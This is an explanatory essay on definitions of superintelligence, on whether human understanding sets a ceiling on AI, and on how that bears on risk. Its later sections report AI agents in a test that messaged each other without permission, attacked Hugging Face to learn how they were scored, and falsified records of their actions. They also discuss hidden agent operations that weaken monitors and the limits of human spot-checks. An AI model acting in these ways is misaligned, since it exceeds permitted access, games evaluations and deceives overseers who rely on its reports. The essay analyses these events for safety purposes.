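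Radiology gives some support to the view that people with tools can keep up with AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better within five years. Narayanan points out in a set of slides that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He suggests this is because a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, not because researchers have identified something radiologists do better than AI.

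If he is right, radiologists have kept their jobs without having to keep up. *AI as Normal Technology* tends to claim both that people can keep up with AI and that they can stay in charge of it. But people can stay in charge of a system that does the work better than they do, as company owners stay in charge of the engineers they employ. If that happens, though, it is odd to deny that the system is more intelligent in any useful sense.

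*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, another reply, doubts that people would keep their role for long. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed brains, and it isn't clear what work they would move to once machines replaced brain power too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the most powerful people aren't the cleverest, but notes that they hire clever people. It expects AI systems to be able to hire both people and other AI systems.

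## What each definition of superintelligence compares

Definitions of superintelligence differ on five points: whom the AI has to outperform (the comparison class), whether those people have tools, which tasks count, how large the lead must be, and whether both sides get the same time and money. We have to settle these points before we can say whether people are keeping up with AI. For example, an AI could outperform every individual doctor and still do worse than a hospital, or it could outperform the hospital only because the hospital had no AI of its own.

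### From one person to a whole research field

Most definitions compare the AI with individuals. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of AGI that many later writers have used. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" on this scale if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The top level, artificial superintelligence, "outperforms 100% of humans" in the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. In a profession with a million members, a superintelligence would have to outperform even the 10,000 who could still be better than a Virtuoso, though the scale sets no minimum lead.

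In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering (choosing actions that bring about a particular result). They exempt problems where there is little room to improve on human performance. Otherwise, playing noughts and crosses and predicting a biased coin would count against every superintelligence, since no mind can do them much better than people can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on national security, defines superintelligent systems as "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks", with no such exemption.

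In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, uses the second meaning when he paraphrases Sam Altman's view of superintelligence as AI "smarter than all humans combined".

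It isn't clear how to combine people's abilities. In 1999, more than 50,000 people voted on moves in a chess game against Garry Kasparov, who won. If combining people means letting them all vote, humanity may be worse at chess than its best player.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by defining ASI as a system that "exceeds the performance of large human-expert collectives on virtually all tasks". They take a collective's performance to be the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the whole population could achieve, whether through a team of the ideal size or through its best member. A group playing chess could therefore let Kasparov choose every move. Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote the report, had also worked on the 2023 scale, which only required beating individuals.

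For a more concrete standard, the report compares an ASI with tens of thousands of expert-level people working together on one problem for ten years, with the technology of 2010. The ASI would reliably do better, in a tenth of the time or less. People become more capable as their tools improve, so without a fixed date the standard would rise with every new AI model they could use, and Narayanan and Kapoor could keep denying that any AI is more intelligent than the people it helps. However, experts in 2010 had search engines and strong chess programs but no language models, so a system could pass this test and still do worse than experts with today's tools.

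Nobody will ever run the test as described. The nearest substitute is a problem that a whole field has already worked on for years, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Claude proved it after generations of mathematicians had failed, but they weren't a coordinated team of tens of thousands, and Alpöge guided Claude for part of the way. One such success is also little evidence of how Claude would compare on virtually all tasks.

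Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition, which counts a system as an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. This would directly settle whether people with tools can keep up. They rejected it partly because it might be much harder to meet, since people could go on improving even very capable systems. They also worried that readers would take it to mean people were obsolete, even though somebody would still have to decide what to use the system for.

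### Learning speed, price and control

Goldfeder and colleagues call their alternative to AGI Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do". It can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The system doesn't need to have all these skills at once, and is measured by how quickly it acquires new ones. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer this to a test of performance because testers would otherwise have to keep adding tasks. Measuring speed only partly solves this problem, because testers would still have to choose which skills to time. The paper also doesn't specify what makes a task useful.

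Measuring learning speed gives very different results from Chollet's measure of efficiency. AlphaZero took about four hours to learn to play chess better than the leading program of the time, but it played millions of games against itself in that time. It learned in less time than any human ever has, but needed far more games than a human does. Goldfeder and colleagues mostly write about speed, but at one point they add efficiency "under realistic resource constraints", which could rank AlphaZero below humans as a learner.

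*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) gives the only one of these definitions that holds costs equal. The AI competes against teams of experts, or the best existing software, on a fixed set of tests with the same infrastructure and price limits. In each family of similar tasks, the AI's average lead divided by its standard error must reach a set threshold, for example two. The AI must also score well on coordination and cost, and keep improving itself without slowing down in at least 80% of the families.

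An AI that leads the experts by two standard errors is probably better than they are, but it may not be much better. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that the gap between the AI's score and the experts' has a standard deviation of 0.1 across tasks. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.01, so the AI needs an average lead of 0.02. With 10,000 tasks, a lead of 0.002 is enough.

Chojecki also proves that a "baby AGI" will become superintelligent after using a finite amount of resources, if certain conditions hold. One condition is that whenever the AI's lead in some family of tasks is too small, using more resources increases that lead at no less than a fixed rate. This assumes that no family has a ceiling near the human level. If one family were predicting tosses of a biased coin, the lead would stay at zero however many resources the system used, and it could never become superintelligent.

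In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced AI to government testing. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control. The definition also covers AI that somebody could easily modify to have all three features, so developers can't avoid the label by holding one back.

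The bill's bar for performance is matching people at most tasks, which is surprisingly low because many writers call that AGI. Demis Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI. Kahn quotes him as requiring "all the cognitive capabilities humans can—and I mean all", including those of the greatest scientists and artists. An AI could therefore be a superintelligence under the bill before Hassabis would call it an AGI. This may be sensible for a law about testing, because regulators would want to examine a system before it was far beyond them.

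The European Union's AI Act does not use the term "superintelligence" or compare models with people. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that match or exceed the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this standard. Officials can check that number against a company's records, but it does not measure what the model can do.

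| Definition | Whom the AI must beat | Their tools | Tasks | Lead | Equal time and cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Every individual | Not stated | A broad range; physical tasks optional | Any | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Every individual | Not stated | Almost all prediction and steering, where there is room to improve | "Much" more capable | Not stated |
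| October 2025 statement | "All humans" | Not stated | "Essentially all" cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | Not stated |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | "Humans" | Not stated | "Virtually all" | "Vastly" | Not stated |
| Altman, as Kahn paraphrases him | All humans combined | Not stated | Not stated | Any | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Technology of 2010 | Virtually all | Reliably better | No: the AI gets a tenth of the time; cost not stated |
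| Goldfeder and colleagues | "Humans" | Not stated | Any human task, and useful tasks beyond humans | Any, after learning | Learning speed is the score; cost not stated |
| Chojecki | Teams of experts or the best software | The same infrastructure | Every family in a fixed set of tests | About two standard errors | Same price limits |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | "Human" performance | Not stated | Most | None; matching is enough | Not stated |

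### Quantity is enough

None of the definitions in the table requires an AI to have thoughts that people couldn't follow. They define superintelligence by performance, so a system that thinks exactly as people do could in principle satisfy any of them through speed, memory and copies. Morris and colleagues chose this approach deliberately. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they hold that what matters is what a system can do, not how it does it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building superintelligence, explicitly says that the AI's lead could be in "generality, quality, speed, and/or other measures".

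Some definitions include skills that people lack, but these don't require a new kind of thinking, because people could still understand how a machine performed them. Goldfeder and colleagues include useful tasks outside the human domain, and Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals or communicate with animals. The conditions about self-improvement don't require a new kind of thinking either, since human engineers already improve AI systems by changing their code.

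Only quality superintelligence, one of Bostrom's three forms, requires a better kind of mind. Among the other definitions, the one that Genewein and colleagues rejected comes closest to requiring this. If people could add nothing to a system even with plenty of time, we could reasonably suspect that they no longer understood what it was doing. But they might also have nothing to add because the system had already tried everything they would suggest.

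So someone who agrees with Deutsch that no mind can have a wider range than ours can still expect superintelligence under any definition in the table. An AI that met one of these definitions wouldn't refute Deutsch's claim.

### A good expert, sped up and copied

A hypothetical AI does every kind of desk work as well as an expert at the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and never has a better idea than such an expert would. It thinks a hundred times as fast as a person, and its owner can run ten thousand copies. In a year, one copy running day and night does as much thinking as a person does in 876,000 hours, or 438 working years of 2,000 hours each. Ten thousand copies do about 4.4 million working years of thinking in the same time.

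Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, this system is probably a superintelligence. It matches people at most tasks and, as an expert programmer, could presumably modify itself. The classification depends on whether it could do so in ways that escape control. Speed and the number of copies aren't part of the definition, so a single copy at normal speed would probably qualify too.

For the definitions that compare the AI with individuals, the result depends on how much time is allowed. If a legal brief is due in eight hours, one copy can put in 800 hours of work and all the copies together eight million. The best lawyer in the world is unlikely to do better in a single working day. But if both sides can take as long as they like and a judge sees only the finished briefs, the system does no better than a 90th-percentile lawyer, and many people will beat it. That makes it an Expert AGI on the scale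 of Morris and colleagues, two levels below superintelligence.

Neither Morris and colleagues nor Yudkowsky and Soares specify a time limit, so their definitions leave open whether the system is superintelligent. The same is true of *Superintelligence Strategy*, and of the October 2025 statement if "all humans" means each human individually. Time limits are normal in real life, which favours calling the system superintelligent. But more time doesn't improve every kind of work. A competent composer given a hundred times as long probably still wouldn't write Beethoven's late quartets. If enough tasks are like that, the system doesn't outperform everyone at virtually all tasks, even under a time limit.

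Suppose the group in Genewein and colleagues' test has 50,000 experts. In ten years they do 500,000 years of work, which the AI's copies could do in about six weeks if the work divided perfectly. The AI has one year, which leaves 46 weeks, about 9% of the group's ten years, for things that can't go faster, such as growing cells or waiting for a factory. It could meet the deadline on a large software project but would miss it on a drug that needs five years of trials. The group also has an advantage in talent, because it can include the best people in the world. On a problem that depends on one brilliant idea, the group might succeed in ten years where the AI never would. The AI probably falls short of "virtually all tasks", mainly because so much human work involves waiting.

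If "smarter than all humans combined" refers to the amount of thinking, the ten thousand copies are far too few. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, so humanity does roughly 800 times as much work in a year as the copies do. Matching that would take around eight million copies. If the phrase refers to the quality of the best thinking, no number of copies is enough, because each copy is less able than the best people.

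The system might score very well on Goldfeder and colleagues' measure. If it learns as people do but a hundred times as fast, it needs about five weeks to learn a skill that takes a person ten years, provided it can practise without waiting for real-world events. But it stops improving at the level of a good expert, so whether it meets their definition depends on whether "exceed humans" means most humans or the best ones.

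A faster copy of a human expert fails Chojecki's test. The cost score divides good results per hour by cost per hour, which gives good results per dollar, so extra speed doesn't raise the score if the hourly cost rises in proportion. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and finishes one task an hour. A copy that finishes a hundred tasks an hour but costs $10,000 an hour to run gets the same score. A cheaper copy would score higher but still fail, because the test also requires higher-quality work than a team of experts produces, and the copy only matches one good expert. Nothing in the example indicates that the copy improves itself, which the test requires too.

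Bostrom would presumably call the system superintelligent, because he accepts speed and numbers as forms of superintelligence and his definition doesn't specify how large the lead must be.

### Uneven ability and "virtually all domains"

The imaginary system is equally good at everything, but real AI systems aren't. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that this unevenness is not a passing defect. It calls human intelligence familiar and AI strange, because AI combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns not seen in people. The unevenness appears even within one domain. A program that recognises objects in pictures very reliably may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after somebody changes the image in a way no person would notice. Optical illusions fool people in ways that might look just as ridiculous to a machine, but we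 don't conclude that people lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, because the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Suppose an AI scores 95 at mathematics and 40 at making sense of a cluttered room, and a person scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, the person wins by 70 to 67.5. If mathematics counts double, the AI wins by about 77 to 67. Nobody has a neutral way to choose the weights, including Legg and Hutter, who give more weight to simpler environments.

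Definitions of superintelligence partly avoid this objection, because a system that beats people at every task ranks above them however the tasks are weighted. The objection still applies to definitions that say "virtually all", which allow a few exceptions, because the number of exceptions depends on how tasks are grouped. Chess, Go and draughts could count as three domains or one, and everything that requires hands could count as a single exception or thousands. *Defining AI Agents* reports a related criticism of Morris and colleagues' scale, which classes every system as either narrow or general. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel would replace the two classes with five levels of generality.

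Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think AI is unlikely to outperform us at virtually all intellectual tasks. They write that as long as AI systems are built differently from us, we will probably keep some strengths that they lack. AI is much more likely, in their view, to become what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, far ahead of people in some areas and behind them in others.

Because AI systems are designed differently from humans, people will probably remain better at some things, but this isn't guaranteed. Aeroplanes are faster and stronger than birds but still can't land on a branch, while a phone works nothing like an abacus and is better at every calculation. Developers also look for weaknesses and train systems to overcome them, and a gap can close quickly once they can measure it, as happened with ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2026. The prediction that people will keep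 some advantages is therefore safer for the next few years than for the long run.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do with a computer. He considers Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" there, but still well behind people on parts of many tasks. He finds these weaknesses harder to describe than those of earlier models because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts.

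### The same models at work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has looked for such weaknesses by giving models its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the first round in October 2026 covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders scored the work against a list of what they would expect of an employee. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the AI.

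The best models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding than at work that depends on judgement. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing a token budget so small that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher could also set the budget too low, but a good one would notice why so many answers were missing.

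A second round in November included newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

"None on any task" is weaker evidence of the models' limits than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt and Epoch had begun to automate that work. If Epoch drops each task once a model can do it, models will always fail the tasks that are left. The standard is also demanding. Epoch hires people for this kind of work and trains them in its methods, so many capable outsiders might fail too.

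Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with superiority in virtually all domains. An early version of Astra had made progress on mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for at least a decade, but its successor still can't plan a research project to the standard of one small organisation. By most of the definitions in the table, the best public models of November 2026 are not superintelligent because their weakest abilities fall short.

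This also makes the definitions a poor guide to what AI can already do. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AGI is too vague a goal because AI abilities don't all arrive together. A system could threaten national security and still not qualify as an AGI because it can't fold clothes or drive a car. The paper recommends watching for three abilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It still treats "superintelligence" as a useful term, although a system that can't fold clothes might not meet that definition either.

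## What a ceiling would change about the risk

Whether an AI has thoughts that no human could follow may matter little to how dangerous it is. People who fear superintelligence mainly worry that AI systems will outcompete us, improve themselves too fast for anyone to respond, or act in ways that nobody manages to check. If no mind can have a wider range of thought than ours, some versions of these arguments fail, but most survive because they depend only on speed, numbers and good coordination.

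### Why Egan isn't worried

Greg Egan, who suspects that we could understand anything aliens told us, is also sceptical about runaway AI. Under a 2011 interview with Yudkowsky on the mathematician John Baez's blog, a commenter who was presumably the real Egan complained that Yudkowsky and Bostrom contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely disasters to make their own projects look more worthwhile than anything else. Such calculations are unstable because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. For a disaster that would kill eight billion people, the first means 8,000 expected deaths and the second means eight.

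This complaint only works if runaway AI is immensely unlikely. In *What To Do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant traced Egan's low estimate to a theme of his fiction, that all minds face the same computing bottlenecks and so can't differ enormously in ability. The objection in another comment was that Egan assumed people would always get whatever software they needed to keep level with the AI systems of the day.

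A commenter in the same discussion replied that even extreme confidence in Egan's premise wouldn't rule out an explosion of AI capabilities. AI systems could still be millions of times faster than people, multiply by copying, coordinate better than any human group and match the best existing performance in every field. The commenter added that growth rates changed enormously in the Industrial Revolution, although people had the same brains as before. This reply seems right, because Egan's claim is about what people could understand with enough patience and a very large notebook, and the danger is what might happen before they have had time to understand it.

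In *Greg Egan and the SIAI?*, another LessWrong thread, a commenter replies more bluntly, suggesting that Egan try telling the Aztecs about equal footing. The Aztecs and the Spaniards who conquered them in 1521 had the same kind of brain, and an Aztec could have learned to make steel. The example is messy because smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies contributed much to the Spanish victory. But those advantages didn't require the Spaniards to think better either, so they hardly help Egan's case.

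### A familiar malfunction, faster and larger

The argument that intelligence has exactly eight modes offers a more practical kind of reassurance. If it is right, machines can be "super-equipped" but never superintelligent, and the danger is that they will malfunction in ways people already do, but faster and on a larger scale. For example, HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has orders to make the mission succeed and to hide the mission's purpose from the crew, and it resolves the conflict by killing them. HAL doesn't need superior intelligence to do this, only control of the life support. On this view, fear of incomprehensible minds encourages fatalism, while engineers can study a familiar malfunction and build monitors that catch it early.

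The advice to study malfunctions is good whether or not there is a ceiling. But a range ceiling doesn't guarantee that the malfunctions will be familiar, because it limits what a mind can understand, not its goals or habits. AlphaZero's ideas were within the grandmasters' reach, but the grandmasters had still missed them. The engineers also need time to diagnose a fault. If that takes them a week, they can deal with a system that would need a year to do serious damage, but not one that would need an afternoon.

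On the same view, a result that an AI could never explain to people would be noise rather than intelligence. That may be a reasonable way to use the word "intelligence", but it doesn't make people any safer, because a plan for draining a bank's accounts works equally well whether or not anyone can explain it.

### Outcompeting people

To outcompete people, AI systems would have to do enough valuable work better or more cheaply than people do. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the number of AI models developers can run grows 25-fold a year, 500 times as fast as the number of human researchers. Since 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%, this implies that the number of researchers grows by about 5% a year. If AI systems now do a thousandth as much research as people, at those rates they would catch up in a little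 over two years, even if no copy became better at research.

In the interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman describes a change from millions of human scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs to billions and trillions of AI ones. Given how much the arrival of early humans changed the biosphere, he would be surprised if so large a change did not have a comparable effect on the world.

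A group gains less from its size if its members can't combine their work. Yudkowsky thinks Kasparov could beat thousands of opponents in his game against the world because human speech is too slow to combine many brains into one good player. AI systems can exchange information much faster, though copies of one system may all make the same mistake. Boaz Barak doubts that intelligence alone gives anyone much power, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose adult life was rather sad. But he accepts that simulating merely average people, in larger numbers and at higher speed, would speed up scientific discovery.

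So this argument holds even without a difference in kind. A ceiling would still help the losing side, because nobody could build a weapon or a business that rivals could never understand. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb only four years after the United States did. But if the leader's researchers were AI systems running a thousand times as fast as people, they would do another 4,000 years of thinking while their human rivals spent four years catching up.

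### Chollet's essay against an intelligence explosion

The argument from self-improvement goes back to Good, who expected machines to design better machines. Chollet rejected it in a 2017 essay. In an interview clip, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says his first reason is that the idea relies on an implicit definition of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.

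Chollet argued that intelligence is situational, meaning that a brain works only with a suitable body, upbringing and set of problems. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days. He also wrote that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to society. If intelligence is situational in this way, improving an AI's "brain" without changing its surroundings would achieve little, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output. Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience, but pointed out that this doesn't mean it needs a lot. He asked why it would matter if an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body.

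Chollet also cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied with an example about tossing a coin that may be biased. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, which goes back to Laplace, gives heads a chance of

(heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 151 ÷ 227, or about 67%. If the coin does land heads 73% of the time, Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed rule after a couple of hundred tosses. Unlike the fixed rule, it can also learn the bias of any other coin. A person is even more general, and would soon notice if the coin kept repeating heads, tails, tails. So in a world with patterns, one mind can be more general than another, and the theorem gives no reason to think human minds are the most general possible.

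Chollet's essay says that most human intelligence is outside our brains, in books, tools and institutions. He argued that no individual could build a human-level AI, and that if civilisation manages it, the work will have taken billions of people thousands of years. He concluded that one AI couldn't design its own successor either, and would only contribute to civilisation as people do. According to MIRI's reply, this assumes that no single agent can get much further on a problem than all of civilisation has, which is false for Go. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and overtook all human knowledge of the game after playing itself for three days.

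Yudkowsky asked what makes designing an AI different from playing Go. One possible answer is that a Go program can play another game immediately and know for certain who won, while researchers may have to train a model for weeks to test an idea for a better AI. That is a good reason to expect AI design to progress more slowly than Go programs did, but it has nothing to do with a limit on intelligence.

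Chollet's point about civilisation can also support the case for danger. If people owe most of their abilities to accumulated knowledge, AI systems with no more range than we have could accumulate it too, and faster. *New report*, which outlines a 2013 study by Yudkowsky, asks how much of our lead over chimpanzees comes from greater individual intelligence and how much from a one-time gain when our ancestors began to accumulate knowledge. The more of that lead comes from accumulated knowledge, the less an AI would need a better kind of mind to get far ahead of us.

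Chollet also argued that if brains were what mattered, people with exceptionally high IQs would have solved the great unsolved problems and taken over the world. Yudkowsky replied that all humans have nearly the same brain, so the differences between them are weak evidence of what other designs could do. Even the smartest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but that didn't mean people couldn't reach the Moon.

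### Where self-improvement would stop

Chollet's last main argument was that self-reinforcing processes run into bottlenecks, which is why science, for example, has made only steady progress. Econlib (2013) had similarly argued four years earlier that such processes eventually level off, and that even people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter. The comparison with people is weak, because psychologists can't rewrite their own brains, while developers can change an AI's code and retrain it. But if intelligence has a maximum possible efficiency, self-improvement must level off at some point.

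Suppose an AI starts with a person's learning efficiency and each new version closes half of the remaining gap to the bound. If people are at 10% of the bound, the first three new versions will reach 55%, 77.5% and about 89%. Each improvement is smaller than the one before, as Econlib predicts, but the AI still ends up almost ten times as efficient as we are. If people are already at 90%, it ends up only about 11% more efficient. In both cases, each new version might take a year or an hour. The ceiling limits how far the AI can improve, but its existence alone doesn't determine how fast the AI improves or how far it surpasses us.

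Yudkowsky calls the opposite mistake "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova isn't infinitely hot, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit.

The speed of the process depends mostly on the work that can't be sped up. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times as fast as now but whose computers are no faster. He guessed that progress might speed up only 50 times, even if they chose smaller experiments. By Amdahl's formula, a 50-fold speedup means that about 2% of the original time goes to work that doesn't speed up. If that share were 20%, progress would be about five times as fast.

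A commenter in *What To Do* made the bolder estimate that thinking alone might repeat the whole history of AI research in a few hours or weeks. In 2011 the field was about half a million hours old, and computer parts can work at a million times human speed. But if even 1% of those hours had been spent waiting for things that can't be hurried, that part alone would take 5,000 hours, or about seven months. The share has probably grown since then, because much recent progress has come from larger training runs.

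Another participant argued that software also has ceilings. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each takes at least n² steps, because the answer has n² entries, and the best method known in theory takes slightly fewer than n^2.4. For a thousand rows, ignoring constant factors, that leaves room for a method at most about 16 times as fast. An AI seeking large gains would therefore need better hardware too, which requires factories and people willing to help. The reply was that computers clearly had room to improve at skills in which people still far outperformed them, and that a modest gain in a skill such as predicting markets could bring enormous wealth. Even when arithmetic is already efficient, the programs built from it can improve, as chess programs have done greatly while using the same basic operations.

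Suppose, finally, that people have reached both ceilings. An AI could then improve itself only by becoming faster, cheaper or more numerous. It couldn't hide in a basement and develop ideas beyond ours, and running many copies would require data centres and power stations, which governments can find and inspect. This is a better reason for reassurance than Egan's, but a limited one, because more efficient software would let an existing data centre run more copies, and companies are building new data centres anyway.

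### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

An incident at OpenAI shows how much AI systems can do in large numbers, even when people can still follow their thinking. The company was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission, sending over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the tests were scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

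The number of agents clearly mattered. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Speed mattered too, since the attack began within three days of the first message.

The agents showed little sign of thinking beyond human reach. The investigators could explain their plans and motives in ordinary language, and the plans rested partly on a mistake. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers but thought the scoring system would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the answers would have passed. Hundreds of agents attacked another company while trying to solve a problem that apparently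 didn't exist. This fits fairly well with the description of a familiar malfunction at greater speed and scale.

This evidence is incomplete, because human investigators could easily miss a plan that no human could understand. Having many agents helped only because each was already a skilled hacker, and a thousand beginners would have achieved much less.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra writes that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating by AI systems known six months earlier. She was struck by its scale and by the agents' cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She expects that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them. None of these steps requires a better kind of mind than ours. "More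 than halfway" is only an impression, though, and Cotra notes that these agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people.

The agents' cooperation is also relevant to Chollet's argument about civilisation. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and developed rules for managing it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes David Rein of METR, who wasn't involved in the report, calling them a "complex mini-society of AIs". Their cooperation lasted for days rather than centuries, but it shows that agents can begin to build shared knowledge without anyone asking them to.

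### Who would have time to check

People might be unable to check an AI's reasoning because nobody could follow it, however long they tried. Only this problem requires the AI's intelligence to differ in kind from human intelligence. People can also fail to check reasoning because there is too much of it, because the AI has hidden or falsified it, or because they lack the necessary knowledge and have no time to acquire it.

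In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says that someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related. A patient teacher could have explained it, so the designer's intelligence doesn't differ in kind from that person's. But someone asked to approve the design that afternoon would have had to take it on trust.

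The investigators of the July incident faced a similar shortage of time. They had six days at OpenAI, but three people each reading one message or file a minute would need about 49 working days to read all 70,000. They also had about 1,300 very long records of individual agents' reasoning and actions to analyze. They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to get through the material, and they describe the AI agents that did much of the analysis as often unreliable. Mother Jones reports that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

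A range ceiling would help here by making spot checks possible in principle. If no idea is beyond us, a careful reader with enough time could work out what had happened. About 7% of the records contained small falsifications of what an agent had done, so someone who read 42 records chosen at random would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one falsified record. But if only one of the 1,300 records had been false, the same reader would have had about a 3% chance of picking it. Spot checks are much better at catching common misbehaviour than a rare but serious plot. They also work only if the records are accurate enough for a reader to spot the problem.

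If some of an AI's reasoning were beyond us, more time wouldn't help, and people would have to rely on other AI systems, on tests of behaviour or on not building the AI at all. If there is a ceiling, more time would help, and it is worth providing. Developers could make a system wait for approval before any step that is hard to undo, keep complete records, and ask for explanations written for people rather than the shortest ones that work. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis became far more manageable once others had shortened it. But a mathematician can spend years on a proof without harm in the meantime, while security staff have to stop an attack before it finishes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

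Waiting for a human check also reduces the speed that made the AI valuable. After the incident, OpenAI said it had slowed some of its research while it strengthened security and monitoring. A company that waited for a human check on every important decision would fall behind competitors that didn't, unless they all had to follow the same rule.
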